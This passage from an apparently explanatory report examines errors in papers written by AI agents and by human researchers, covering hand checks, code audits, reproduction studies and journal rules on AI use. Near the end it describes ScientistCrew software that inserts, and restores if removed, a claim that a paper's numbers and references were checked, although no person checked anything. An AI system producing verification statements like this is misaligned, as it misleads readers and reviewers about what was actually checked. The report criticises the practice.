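Errors the system made by itself were harder to catch. Two people checked five finished papers by hand, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single agent without ScientistCrew's checks.

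| Checked by hand | Items | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 618 | 1 |
| Sentences with citations | 82 | 1 |
| Claims | 179 | 5 |
| References | 78 | 0 |

The wrong number was a p-value in one of the single agent's papers. Most of the faulty claims were too broad. One paper by ScientistCrew stated that mislabelled data reduce the accuracy of "linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. The system's own checker matched the sentence to the claim about logistic regression in its list of supported claims and accepted the broader wording.

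Nguyen and Bagci then made the system list what a study had not tested. On the five papers, the old checker caught three of the five faulty claims and the new one caught four. They had written the new rules after seeing these errors, so the improvement needs a test on other papers.

The near-perfect numbers look very different from those in the 135 agent-written papers. ScientistCrew's checks can't explain most of the difference, because the single agent made only one error in 358 numbers without them. These agents had an easier task, because they wrote up completed studies instead of running their own. Recalculating a number, like running the provenance checker on the 135 papers, shows only whether it matches the results files, so it can't reveal a mismatch between the code and the maths.

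### Errors in papers by human researchers

Judging agents' papers fairly requires comparing them with ordinary ones. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* describes the audit most similar to the code checks in the earlier cases. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues took 100 random experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found code for 87. A language model compared each paper with its code, and a second pass tried to refute the findings. The audit reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 as medium or high in severity. Most involved incomplete code or code that differed from the paper's description.

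Eleven researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged 1.7 per cent incorrect, or 10 per cent either incorrect or trivial. Each finding cites a place in the paper and a place in the code, so a person can confirm it much faster than they could have found it. This makes the audit good evidence that code–text mismatches are common in accepted papers. It doesn't show that these mismatches are as serious as those in agents' papers, because nobody has applied the same audit to both.

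Reproducing the results is a stricter test, but a failure is harder to interpret. In July 2026, the company SAI used agents to rerun experiments from the 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, another leading conference. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI completed 105 reproductions. The agents reproduced more than 40 per cent of the claims in each of 34 papers, but more than 80 per cent in only eight. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims. Either way, fewer than one paper in ten had more than 80 per cent of its claims reproduced.

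Many of these failures don't mean that a result was wrong. Some programs lacked files or relied on outdated software, and four papers depended on models that are no longer available. Other failures were real contradictions. One paper's main claimed advantage was training only 0.77 per cent of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31 per cent, about eight times as many.

The agents can also be at fault. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark for reproducing machine-learning papers, every agent failed on most papers, even where the researchers had confirmed the necessary materials were available. On papers that required new training runs, four agents recovered the full reported result only 15 to 27 per cent of the time, and a small set of agent mistakes accounted for most failures. SAI's low success rate therefore partly reflects how well its agents work. A mismatch such as 0.77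 against 6.31 per cent is better evidence of an error, because anyone can confirm it without repeating the experiment.

In a study from late 2025, as 程 describes it, a checker based on GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong equations and faulty steps in proofs. It flagged an average of 4.7 per paper and at least one in 99.2 per cent of papers. Mathematics and formulas accounted for 54 per cent of the errors. Most were probably minor, but about 31 per cent of the NeurIPS papers and 24 per cent of the ICLR papers had at least one that could affect how readers interpret the results.

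In tests of the checker, 83.2 per cent of its flags were correct, and it missed about 40 per cent of real errors. If those rates also hold for the full collection, the average of 4.7 flags per paper includes about 3.9 real errors, and the true average is about 6.5 errors per paper.

Authors now use AI too, so papers from 2025 and 2026 are not a purely human baseline. NeurIPS papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, are a better one, with 3.8 flagged errors per paper compared with 5.9 in 2025. The increase could come from AI use, longer papers or hurried work, but the 2021 count shows that people made plenty of mistakes in formulas without language models.

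### What journals and conferences require

By September 2026, many publishers had rules making authors responsible for checking AI output. Payan and colleagues list such rules at the computing conferences ACL, NeurIPS, CVPR and USENIX, the engineering society IEEE, and the medical journals *BMJ* and *JAMA*. Details vary, but the rules generally require authors to disclose substantial use of generative AI and verify any claims, references, code and analyses it produces. Violations can lead to rejection or to action after publication. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before review, announced a one-year ban for authors when clear evidence, such as invented references, shows that they did not check a language model's output.

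These rules are difficult to enforce because a reader can spot invented references in a paper but can't tell from it whether anyone checked the loss function. In 2026 the organisers of the position-paper track at NeurIPS concluded that they could not rely on authors' declarations because so many submissions seemed to break the rules. Detection programs are an uncertain substitute. 机器之心 reports that one such program, Pangram, rated 42.7 per cent of the track's papers as at least 90 per cent AI-generated with one setting, and 12.7 per cent of them with another.

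TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* allow editors to reject a paper if readers can't work out its problem or experiments, and warn that current systems are unlikely to produce a fully AI-generated paper that meets the standard. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that from January 2027, some submitting authors will have to take an automated interview with greCAPTCHA before review. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the code and complete logs for research by AI agents. Such logs could reveal discarded runs, which an interview can't, but they can't show whether the author understands the method.

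Authors tend to say little about how they checked such work. Payan and colleagues disclose that GPT-5.6 Sol generated their code for statistics and figures and that the first authors verified it, but they don't describe how. By default, the ScientistCrew software adds a sentence to every paper stating that the numbers can be recalculated from the released results and that the references match bibliographic records. This statement is more specific, but the software inserts it automatically and restores it if it disappears, so it is not evidence that a person checked anything.

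A more useful disclosure would name the check and give its result. For a new penalty, authors could report the size of its gradient for each part of the network, measured on a few batches. If The AI Scientist's paper on its regulariser had included these measurements, the workshop reviewers could have spotted the mismatch without opening the code.
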